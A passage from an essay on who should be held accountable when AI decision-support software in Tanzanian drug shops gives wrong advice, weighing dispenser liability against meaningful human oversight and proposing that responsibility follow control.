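One view is that whoever makes the final decision must answer for it. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, write that "frontline workers remain accountable", and call for systems that let users override advice and keep a record that others can review. The best argument is that the person at the counter can see the patient, ask another question and refuse to sell. If she could always blame the software, she would have less reason to check it, and a patient harmed by a foreign company's model might have nobody they could hold responsible. Tanzanian law already makes the dispenser "accountable and answerable for all activities conducted at the respective Outlet", which would presumably include following advice from a phone.

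The opposing view is that a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or time to catch mistakes only serves to take the blame for them. Brey and colleagues acknowledge this danger too, warning that AI introduced without training, supervision and clear accountability can shift liability onto staff who are already under strain. (Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which also funds trials of such tools.)

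Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* that having a human reviewer is not enough to show that a pharmacy's AI system is safe, because "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from quickly dismissing an alert to making an independent assessment. They say real oversight requires enough time, relevant information, training, a route for escalation and an employer who supports staff when they override the system. They add that pharmacists should not be held responsible for AI unless they have the authority to choose, restrict or suspend it.

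By these standards, most dispensers are poorly placed to act as the safeguard. Those in the random-advice experiment did little better without help than if they had guessed, and many dispensers have no clinician to call. They also do not choose the software or decide when to withdraw it.

In an editorial, Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues, who work at a hospital with pharmacists, call for both a pharmacist and a prescriber to review high-risk recommendations, including those about antimicrobials and children's doses. Nobody has yet validated their framework. An ADDO usually has neither a pharmacist nor a prescriber, so applying the framework strictly in drug shops would prevent much of the software's intended use. A programme would have to provide remote reviewers or limit the software to safer tasks, such as checking for danger signs and recommending referral.

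The two views conflict less if people are held responsible only for what they control. A dispenser controls whether she asks about convulsions and whether she sells a medicine the law forbids her to sell, so it is fair to hold her accountable for both. The developer and whoever approved the tool are responsible for a wrong dose in the software, which she does not control. If she calls the supervisor and nobody picks up, the programme should be held responsible for the delay. The hardest case is a plausible but wrong recommendation for a medicine she is allowed to sell. Blaming her makes sense only if a reasonable person with her training would have noticed the mistake.

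Tanzanian law does not divide responsibility in this way, and a private agreement cannot remove a dispenser's legal duties. But a programme could promise in writing to pay for her legal defence if she followed the software's advice in good faith. It could also name the person who must switch the software off when she reports a dangerous error.
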